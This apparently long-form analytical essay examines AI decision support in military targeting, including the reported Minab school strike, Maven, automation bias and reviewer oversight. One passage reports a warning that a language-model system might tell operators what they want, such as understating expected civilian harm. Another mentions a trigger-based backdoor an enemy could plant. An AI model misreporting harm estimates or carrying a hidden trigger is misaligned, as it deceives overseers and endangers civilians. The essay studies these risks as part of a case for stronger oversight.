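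The use of an American missile, the scale of the deaths and the visible presence of a school are therefore well established by fragments, satellite images and the UN inquiry. The role of AI is less certain, because the evidence comes from unnamed officials who described an unpublished report and said there were limits on what they could share.

### Human error and reliance on Maven

Less than three weeks after the strike, Albergotti reported that people, not AI, were to blame. His unnamed sources, former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign, said that analysts had missed changes in satellite images and had either missed public information about the school or failed to add it to the database. The compound was probably a deliberate target from a list that Centcom had maintained for decades. If anyone had identified the school, staff would have removed the site from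 the list. Albergotti added that AI would have been unlikely to make this error, because it can compare images pixel by pixel and process far more information than people can.

Much of this account describes normal procedure. Reviewers "would have" looked at the target again in the last day or two, and would have sent anything odd for computer vision analysis, but his sources didn't know whether anyone had requested that. The account is persuasive about where the false classification came from, but less so about how it went uncorrected until the missiles were launched.

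The later Bloomberg investigation focuses on that second part. The officials said the site, still labelled a Revolutionary Guard facility, was entered into Maven with other potential targets and was among those recommended for the first day. Work on target lists that once took hours took several minutes. Some Centcom personnel relied too much on Maven's AI and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. The officials also blamed cuts to the staff who work to prevent civilian harm.

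Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data" or for finding flaws in the intelligence, and that nothing showed its software had caused the strike. Palantir and the officials could both be right, because software can do what its contract requires and still mislead users who think it does more. Two people familiar with Palantir's contracts told Bloomberg that users often understand such tools differently from how the contract describes them.

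The suspicion is that Maven moved a bad entry quickly towards a strike, and that people who saw the entry inside a modern AI system assumed it had already been checked. This is narrower than the early accusations that a machine had picked out a school. Nobody has shown that Maven invented the target or misread an image of it.

More than 1,000 targets in 24 hours averages one every 86 seconds or less, but planners had prepared many of them beforehand, so this average doesn't show how long anyone spent on Minab. The minutes that Maven took to prepare lists also exclude legal review and the commander's decision. The officials do say that the administration's order for an overwhelming first assault shortened the time to finalise targets. Faster software made that order easier to carry out.

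### What the Centcom personnel expected

Trusting a system to find stale intelligence differs from the kinds of trust that researchers have tested. Participants in the aircraft task and in Holbrook's experiments heard an opinion about a target and decided whether to believe it. If the officials are right, the Centcom personnel relied on the system for a warning it never gave, which is an omission error in the terms used here.

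The absence of a warning is reassuring only if the system would have given one. Suppose 20 of 1,000 entries are outdated. If the software flags 80% of outdated entries and no current ones, 4 of the 984 unflagged entries are outdated, or about 0.4%. If it doesn't check for outdated entries, all 1,000 are unflagged and 2% are outdated. A user who wrongly believes the software makes this check would put the risk at about a fifth of its true level. Accuracy in the software's other tasks would not correct this mistake and might even encourage it.

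It is still hard to say how much such trust contributed at Minab. The strike probably would not have happened without the false classification, since correcting the entry would have taken the school off the list regardless of how much anyone trusted Maven. Misplaced trust made a difference only if someone would have looked for newer images but didn't because they expected the software to do it. The officials speak generally of "some personnel", and their published remarks don't identify anyone who made that choice about this target. With so many targets and so little time, a reviewer who completely distrusted Maven might also have approved the site based on the database.

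As with the Israeli strikes, internal logs could resolve some of these questions, particularly whether anyone requested recent imagery of the site. Interviews might reveal where the belief in an automatic check came from, which Bloomberg's sources could not explain. If training or sales material encouraged that belief, the institution would be as much at fault as the operators.

After the strike, Palantir added functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed, according to a person familiar with the matter. These functions have reportedly caught some anomalies, so users who expect Maven to look for old or contradictory data are now partly right. Palantir has not said publicly what share of bad entries the functions catch.

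## What helps people catch a wrong recommendation

The functions that Palantir added after the Minab strike may catch some outdated entries before a reviewer sees them. People still have to find the rest, and an invented example illustrates how much their working conditions affect whether they do.

Suppose a system recommends 1,000 targets, of which 900 are sound and 100 are wrong. If reviewers reject 60% of the wrong targets and 10% of the sound ones, they approve 40 wrong targets and 810 sound ones. The review reduces the share of wrong targets from 10% to 4.7%, but it also rejects 90 sound targets.

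Suppose commanders halve the review time. If a proper check still takes as long, reviewers can check only half the list, and they approve the other half unread. They let through 70 wrong targets. The approval rate rises from 85% to 92.5%, which someone could mistake for an improvement in the software. If the time per target has halved because the software now produces 2,000 targets for the same staff, 140 wrong ones get through.

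Taking away independent evidence reduces reviewers' ability to catch errors about as much, even if they keep all their time. Suppose that in 50 of 100 wrong recommendations the system misread good data, and in the other 50 the data were wrong, as when a database still lists a school as a barracks. With outside evidence, reviewers catch 60% of each kind, or 30 of 50. With only the system's own data, they still catch 30 of the misreadings but only five (10%) of the errors caused by wrong data, because those targets look just like sound ones.

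| Conditions (invented figures) | Wrong targets approved | Sound targets approved | Share of approved targets that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full time and independent evidence | 40 | 810 | 4.7% |
| Half the time | 70 | 855 | 7.6% |
| Full time, but only the system's data | 65 | 810 | 7.4% |

More time would not solve the problem in the last row, because reviewers who caught every misreading would still approve 45 of the 50 targets based on wrong data.

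### People and AI together

Even the best review in this example lowers accuracy, a common measure of how often decisions are right. A force that approved everything would make the right decision on about 900 of 1,000 targets (90%). With the review, it makes the right decision on about 870 (87%), because reviewers prevent strikes on 60 wrong targets but also reject 90 sound ones.

This matters for reading the largest body of evidence on people working with AI. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. In October, the same researchers repeated the exercise for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (2026), using 1,955 results from 420 papers, though only 171 of those results came with a test of the AI alone. Both analyses use Hedges' *g*, the difference between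 two averages divided by the standard deviation, corrected for small samples.

| Performance of people and AI together | 2024 analysis (95% interval) | 2026 analysis (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Compared with people alone | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| Compared with the better of the two alone | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |

On average, AI helped people, but people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. In the 2024 analysis, the combination beat both when people were better alone (*g* = 0.46), but adding a person lowered performance when the AI was better alone (*g* = −0.54).

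In one experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues describe, people working with an AI did better than the AI alone at one task and worse at another. In sorting pictures of birds, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 81% and the two together 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was also right 73% of the time, but people managed only 55% and the two together 69%. The bird figures imply that people corrected at least 17 of every 27 mistakes the AI made, since accuracy could not otherwise have risen from 73% to 90%. The hotel figures don't show how many mistakes people corrected. For every 100 reviews, people may have corrected no mistakes and spoiled four right answers, or corrected ten and spoiled 14.

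The researchers suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to overrule the AI. If so, a military that lets its analysts' skills decline will benefit less from having them review the AI's recommendations. In older Pentagon figures, analysts were correct 84% of the time and Maven 60%, so people outperformed the AI, as in the bird task. Nobody has published figures that show whether this is true of current versions of Maven.

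Neither analysis measures how often people caught wrong advice. Each experiment scored performance in its own way, and the pooled results mix cases where the AI was right with cases where it was wrong. The 2026 analysis also excluded "Wizard of Oz" experiments, in which researchers fake the AI, which is the easiest way to plant wrong advice. AI agents did the searching, reading and data extraction for the 2026 analysis, and its researchers checked 30 papers at each stage, which they call a sanity check.

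### Telling users how reliable the system is

A reviewer can approve fewer wrong targets simply by rejecting more of everything. Signal detection theory, a method for studying decisions under uncertainty, separates this kind of caution from a real ability to tell good from bad. The ability is

*d′* = *z*(share of wrong targets rejected) − *z*(share of sound targets rejected),

where *z* converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. The reviewers in the example, who reject 60% and 10%, have a *d′* of about 1.53. Suppose a stern warning makes them reject 80% of the wrong targets but leaves *d′* unchanged. They will then reject about 24% of the sound ones, or some 220 targets. Better evidence could let them catch the same 80 wrong targets and still lose only 90 sound ones. A force might accept the first bargain if it cares much more about wrong strikes than missed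 ones, but it should know which it is getting.

Lu Wang, Greg Jamieson and Justin Hollands applied this method to military identification in Canada in the late 2000s. Bryant (2009), in *Combat Identification (15au)*, summarises their work with colleagues on a rifle-mounted aid. The device sends a laser signal, and a transponder on a friendly soldier's helmet answers. If nothing answers, the person could be an enemy, a civilian or a friend whose transponder has failed.

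When the aid gets no answer from a person, how strongly that suggests an enemy depends on how often friends' transponders fail. Suppose 50 friends and 50 enemies appear. If ten friends have broken transponders, the aid gets no answer from 60 people, and one in six of them is a friend. If 25 friends have broken transponders, one in three is a friend, and a soldier should be much slower to shoot. The researchers could calculate how ready participants should be to shoot at each level of reliability and compare that with what they did. This directly measured how far participants relied on the aid too much or too little.

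Participants often misjudged the aid's reliability when they had to work it out for themselves. They trusted the aid more when they believed it was reliable, and relied on it more when they trusted it. Telling them its true reliability led to appropriate trust and reliance. In a later experiment, a symbol that faded as reliability fell helped participants tell friend from enemy, and they relied on the aid more appropriately when the display combined its answer with its reliability. Bryant reports the direction of these results but not their size, and the aid's task was far simpler than judging whether a building is a lawful target.

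Showing a system's confidence in each answer may not help people catch errors, because that confidence may be misplaced. In an experiment with 41 people, Spain and Bliss (2009, *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors*) found that participants were more willing to follow an "expert" aid that expressed high confidence. This is useful only if the aid is highly accurate when it expresses high confidence. The 2024 meta-analysis found that displays of confidence made no significant difference on average.

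The Canadian researchers knew their aid's true reliability because they had set it. An armed force has to measure it for the place and type of target in question, because a system that is right 90% of the time overall can be right 98% of the time about tanks and 60% of the time about vans.

### Explanations and outside evidence

An explanation should help by giving the reviewer something to check. If an analyst can see that the software flagged a van because it stopped at five houses, they may know that the van delivers bread. In the Israeli experiments, more detail closed the gap in approval between the software's strikes and the officers', but this doesn't show whether more detail helps people reject bad recommendations.

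The meta-analyses differ on whether explanations help. The 2024 analysis found no significant benefit. The 2026 analysis found that people improved more, compared with working alone, when the AI gave explanations (*p* = 0.002). That may reflect better explanations from generative AI, but Vaccaro and colleagues call the comparison exploratory, and the experiments with explanations may have differed in other ways.

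For targeting, the date and origin of the evidence may help people catch a wrong recommendation more than the reasoning does. An explanation of the Minab entry could have read "listed as a Revolutionary Guard facility", which would have described the database accurately but not helped anyone spot the error. "Based on a record from seven years ago" might have led someone to look for a newer picture.

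Rosen and Anderson-Samways say that systems using language models should keep readable traces of their reasoning, and that these traces should be faithful, meaning they reflect how the system reached its answer. They also warn that such a system might give its operators the answers they want, such as by understating expected civilian harm. An explanation from the same system would be a poor defence against that.

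Outside evidence has the strongest case in principle, because it can reveal errors that reviewing the system's data would not. Such evidence could be a fresh image, a call to nearby troops or an internet search. It also offers some protection when an enemy has fed false signals to the sensors. If a second reviewer with such evidence rejected 60% of the wrong targets that the first let through, the 40 wrong targets in the example would fall to 16, but the reviewer would also reject another 81 sound targets.

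The support for checking an independent source comes mostly from disasters in which nobody used the outside evidence available, such as the school's listing in Iranian business directories. These cases can't show how often a routine check would succeed. An experiment could measure that by giving half the reviewers one independent source and comparing how many wrong recommendations each group catches.

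### Judging first

A reviewer who records a judgement before seeing the software's answer can't be unconsciously influenced by it. If the two differ, the disagreement is visible and somebody has to resolve it. This seems a sensible precaution, since expectations affect what soldiers report. In another Canadian experiment that Bryant describes, 28 reservists patrolled a simulated village. When their instructions warned of a general threat, they were more likely to report hostile people, and slightly more likely to call a friendly or neutral person hostile. Software that draws a red box around a truck is also warning of a threat, and may affect a reviewer's judgement in a similar way.

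Making a judgement before seeing the AI's recommendation may not be enough to catch a wrong one. Participants in both the aircraft task and Holbrook's drone simulation gave their own answer first, but those in Holbrook's simulation still changed it in most cases where the AI disagreed. Answering first may still have helped, but neither study included a group that saw the advice first, so its effect is unknown.

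Judging a building without seeing the software's label takes time, and it's hard to do independently when the software has chosen which buildings the analyst looks at, because being asked about a building is itself a hint. A force could mix in buildings the software had not flagged, and have analysts judge a random 50 of every 1,000 cases without seeing the label. This wouldn't catch errors in the other 950, but it would show how often analysts and the software disagree when neither has influenced the other.

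### Planted errors

Supervisors can measure how many wrong recommendations a reviewer approves by putting known mistakes into the queue. Occasional planted mistakes might also keep reviewers alert when the system is very accurate.

A catch rate based on only a few planted errors is imprecise. If a reviewer catches 12 of 20, the measured rate is 60%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 39% to 78%. With 200 errors and the same measured rate, the range narrows to about 53% to 67%. It would therefore make more sense to judge a whole unit over several months than to rank individual officers after a week.

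The planted errors also have to resemble real ones. If supervisors plant only misread images, a unit could score well and still approve every target that rests on an old record. Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn that an enemy could tamper with a system so that it fails only when a particular trigger appears, and planted errors would not reveal this. The force must also ensure that no planted target can reach anyone able to fire at it, which is a good reason to start in exercises.

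### The Air Force's DASH experiments

In 2025 the US Air Force ran three experiments called DASH, short for Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. They are among the few recent tests in which military personnel and AI planning tools worked on the same problems. The first was a two-week event in Las Vegas in April. Developers worked alongside military operators to build prototypes, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*. The Air Force said AI made planning seven times faster with no more mistakes than people made.

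Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reported that AI tools wrote ten courses of action in roughly eight seconds, while staff using their usual methods wrote three in about 16 minutes. Each course of action was a detailed plan for striking a set of targets with given aircraft and weapons. Major General Robert Claude, a member of the project team, said that not all of the AI's plans would work. The errors were subtle, such as a sensor that didn't suit the weather.

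The Department of War, as the administration now calls the Defense Department, gave a more positive account, describing the software's accuracy as "on par with human performance". The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* noted the difference in tone. Both accounts could be true if people's plans had as many faults as the software's.

In one hour, two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems. In one case, a single adjustment to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to over 90%. If 70% of 6,000 solutions were valid, 1,800 would be flawed, and a person who spent one minute on each solution would need 100 hours to check one hour's output.

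*Human-machine teaming in battle management*, an official Air Force article by Henley, reports on the third experiment, held in September. It found that 97% of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48% of the plans made by people, who took about 19 minutes. The participants came from the American, British and Canadian forces.

The Air Force evaluated the plans itself, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). Neither article mentions outside judges, or says whether the judges knew which plans came from software. The comparison also sets the best of several tools against typical human performance. Colonel John Ohlund, who led the project, volunteered further caveats:

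- The organisers deliberately chose unfamiliar problems and put the participants under stress. One airman had two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare.
- Everyone worked with unclassified approximations of the data that personnel normally use.
- The company with the best tool had cleaned up the spreadsheets and converted the written briefings so that its software could use them.
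- None of the tools was ready for operations, and writing courses of action is one of 13 steps towards a plan that a force can carry out.

The simulation didn't fully include weather either. Staff introduced its effects by hand, for example by announcing that an airfield had closed. The known errors in the second experiment included a mismatch between sensor and weather, so the 97% may come from a test that was easier in an area where the software had been weak.

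These results support using AI to draft plans. They provide very little evidence on whether people catch bad ones, because neither account describes planted errors or reports how often participants rejected a flawed plan. Henley writes that operators' trust steadily increased. One lieutenant, sceptical at first, called some of the outputs "about 80% solutions" and said this increased her trust. Her trust could be calibrated, if she went on to find and fix the missing 20%.

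### Training and accountability

Most proposals for safer military AI include training. A political declaration on military AI, which nearly 60 countries had endorsed by October 2024, urges states to train users to understand a system's limits and to reduce automation bias. Kahn and colleagues found that West Point cadets followed wrong advice less often than civilians, but they acknowledge that their results don't prove training explains the difference.

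The content of the training probably matters more than its length. Practice alone may only make people comfortable with the system, as happened with the targeter who clicked "accept" on Maven. The Canadian participants couldn't infer an aid's reliability from using it, but improved when they were told how reliable it was. So a good course would show officers the system's measured error rates, let them work through cases where it fails, and tell them afterwards which failures they missed. Researchers could test them months later on errors they had not seen.

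Accountability could also help by giving people a motive to use the time and evidence they have. Rosen and Anderson-Samways propose that a specific person in the chain of command answer for each engagement that involves an AI-generated target. They also want operators to review every such target carefully at each stage of the targeting process.

Judging the accountable officer by results would work badly, since the force often never learns who was in the building, and a careless officer whose system is right 95% of the time will usually look good. It would be fairer to judge whether the officer checked the date of the evidence, consulted a second source and recorded any doubts. But the officer needs enough time to do this. Reviewing 1,000 targets once, at 12 minutes each, takes 200 hours, or 25 eight-hour shifts. If a commander allows two shifts, the officer can review only 80 targets at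 that pace, and making the officer accountable for all 1,000 mostly decides in advance who will be blamed.

### Directive 3000.09

American policy, set out in Directive 3000.09, calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, an approach that Kahn says officials chose deliberately. But Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out that the directive covers fully and semi-autonomous weapons, not decision-support software.

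The same recognition software can therefore fall under different rules depending on how its output is used. The directive applies to a missile that uses the software to choose a truck without further human involvement, but it doesn't cover a list where the software ranks the truck first and an officer approves it 20 seconds later.

The law of war still governs a strike when commanders use decision-support software, and the commander is still responsible for it. Lyngaas (2026), in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, reports that beyond this the law sets no explicit limits on where in the targeting process a force may use AI. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told senators this spring that "AI is not making lethal decisions." Even if that is true of every strike, it does not establish how much the person who decided had checked. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting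 may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports that witnesses made a similar point to Congress in September, saying that human approval may not be enough to ensure control.

Rosen and Anderson-Samways would extend the directive to decision support and require a legal review of such systems as a "means or method of warfare". A rule that broad could cover a lot of harmless software, including programs that format orders or draw maps. It would be easier to apply if it covered only software that nominates targets, estimates civilian harm or affects how certain an identification appears.

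A new rule would also have to specify what happens when careful review can't keep up. War on the Rocks' *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* argues that Western forces can't maintain their current standard of oversight while targeting at machine speed. It calls on allied governments to agree now on which judgements must remain human. The simplest alternative is for a force to strike no more targets than its reviewers can check, which gives up some of the speed it bought the software for.

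### The inspector general's review

The United States had a plan for several of these remedies. In January 2022, five months after the Kabul strike, the defence secretary ordered a programme to reduce civilian harm. The resulting plan had 11 objectives and 133 actions, due by the end of the 2025 fiscal year. In May 2026, the Pentagon's internal watchdog, the DoD Inspector General (2026), reported that the department had not fully met any of the 11 objectives.

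By February 2025 the department had mostly completed seven of 11 objectives and partly completed the other four, despite slow hiring and weak direction from the steering committee. Then the acting policy chief and the Army secretary proposed to cut or abolish much of the programme. The defense secretary had announced no decision by April 2026, but parts of the department acted as if he had. The steering committee stopped meeting, specialist staff left or moved to other jobs, and an official at one combatant command said the command had largely given up its civilian-harm staff and functions by March 2025.

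The Army had restarted a school for red teams, independent groups that look for flaws in a plan and alternatives to it. Under the programme, these teams were meant to help prevent mistaken identification of targets, much like the analyst who searches for evidence against a suspicion. The Army later halted funding for the instructors.

The DoD Inspector General also found that combatant commands needed common standards for positive identification and standard training on cognitive bias. Most of them had not carried out strikes recently and had to write much of their own guidance. The Joint Special Operations Command had built its own bias training and included it in mission rehearsals, which shows that such training is practical. Another action was meant to standardise the words that intelligence and operations staff use for degrees of certainty. The inspector general judged that the Joint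 Staff's work on it fell short, which the Joint Staff disputed. Without such a standard, one officer may write "probable" to mean 60% and another may read it as 90%, so the confidence level shown on even a carefully designed display could be misunderstood when staff describe it in an email.

The department only partly accepted the recommendations, and the inspector general listed all of them as unresolved. The Joint Staff replied that it already shares lessons and bias training, and that the department continues to meet its legal duties, but the report says the department "may not comply" with a policy that federal law requires. Just Security, a law and policy journal, concludes that the Pentagon is breaking both its own policy and the law. In The Intercept (2026), a former head of harm assessments at the Pentagon's civilian-protection centre called the report a "whitewash" that played down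 the damage.

Joint Staff and combatant command officials told the inspector general's evaluators, who were reviewing a civilian-harm programme, that losing the money and people increases the risk of civilian casualties. The evaluation did not test whether the programme's staff catch wrong targets, with or without AI, so it can't show that the cuts led to any particular strike.

### Records of what the software did

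Many of the remedies above depend on knowing when AI contributed to a strike, and the Pentagon apparently can't always tell. Hehir (2026), in *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*, writes that the department, when asked about 2024 strikes in Iraq that reportedly killed civilians, answered that it was not possible to determine whether AI had been used. Centcom's technology chief had said that Maven helped identify targets in the same campaign.

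A useful record would include the software version, what it displayed, the age of its sources, what the reviewer opened and for how long, and the reasons for the decision. It would also have to cover rejected targets. If a force keeps only the 850 approvals from the opening example, nobody can learn that reviewers rejected 60 wrong targets and 90 sound ones. Officers who know that the system logs their clicks may open files without reading them, so supervisors would still need to plant errors to check whether reviews are as careful as they appear in the log.

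The force must also find out afterwards whom it hit. The Army was building a data platform to give the whole department a standard way to report and record incidents of civilian harm. It had finished three of five test releases and expected to start using the platform on 1 October 2025, but stopped paying for it. According to The Intercept, on the day the inspector general's findings came out, the commander of the war in Iran said that the United States had no way to corroborate reports of strikes on schools and hospitals.
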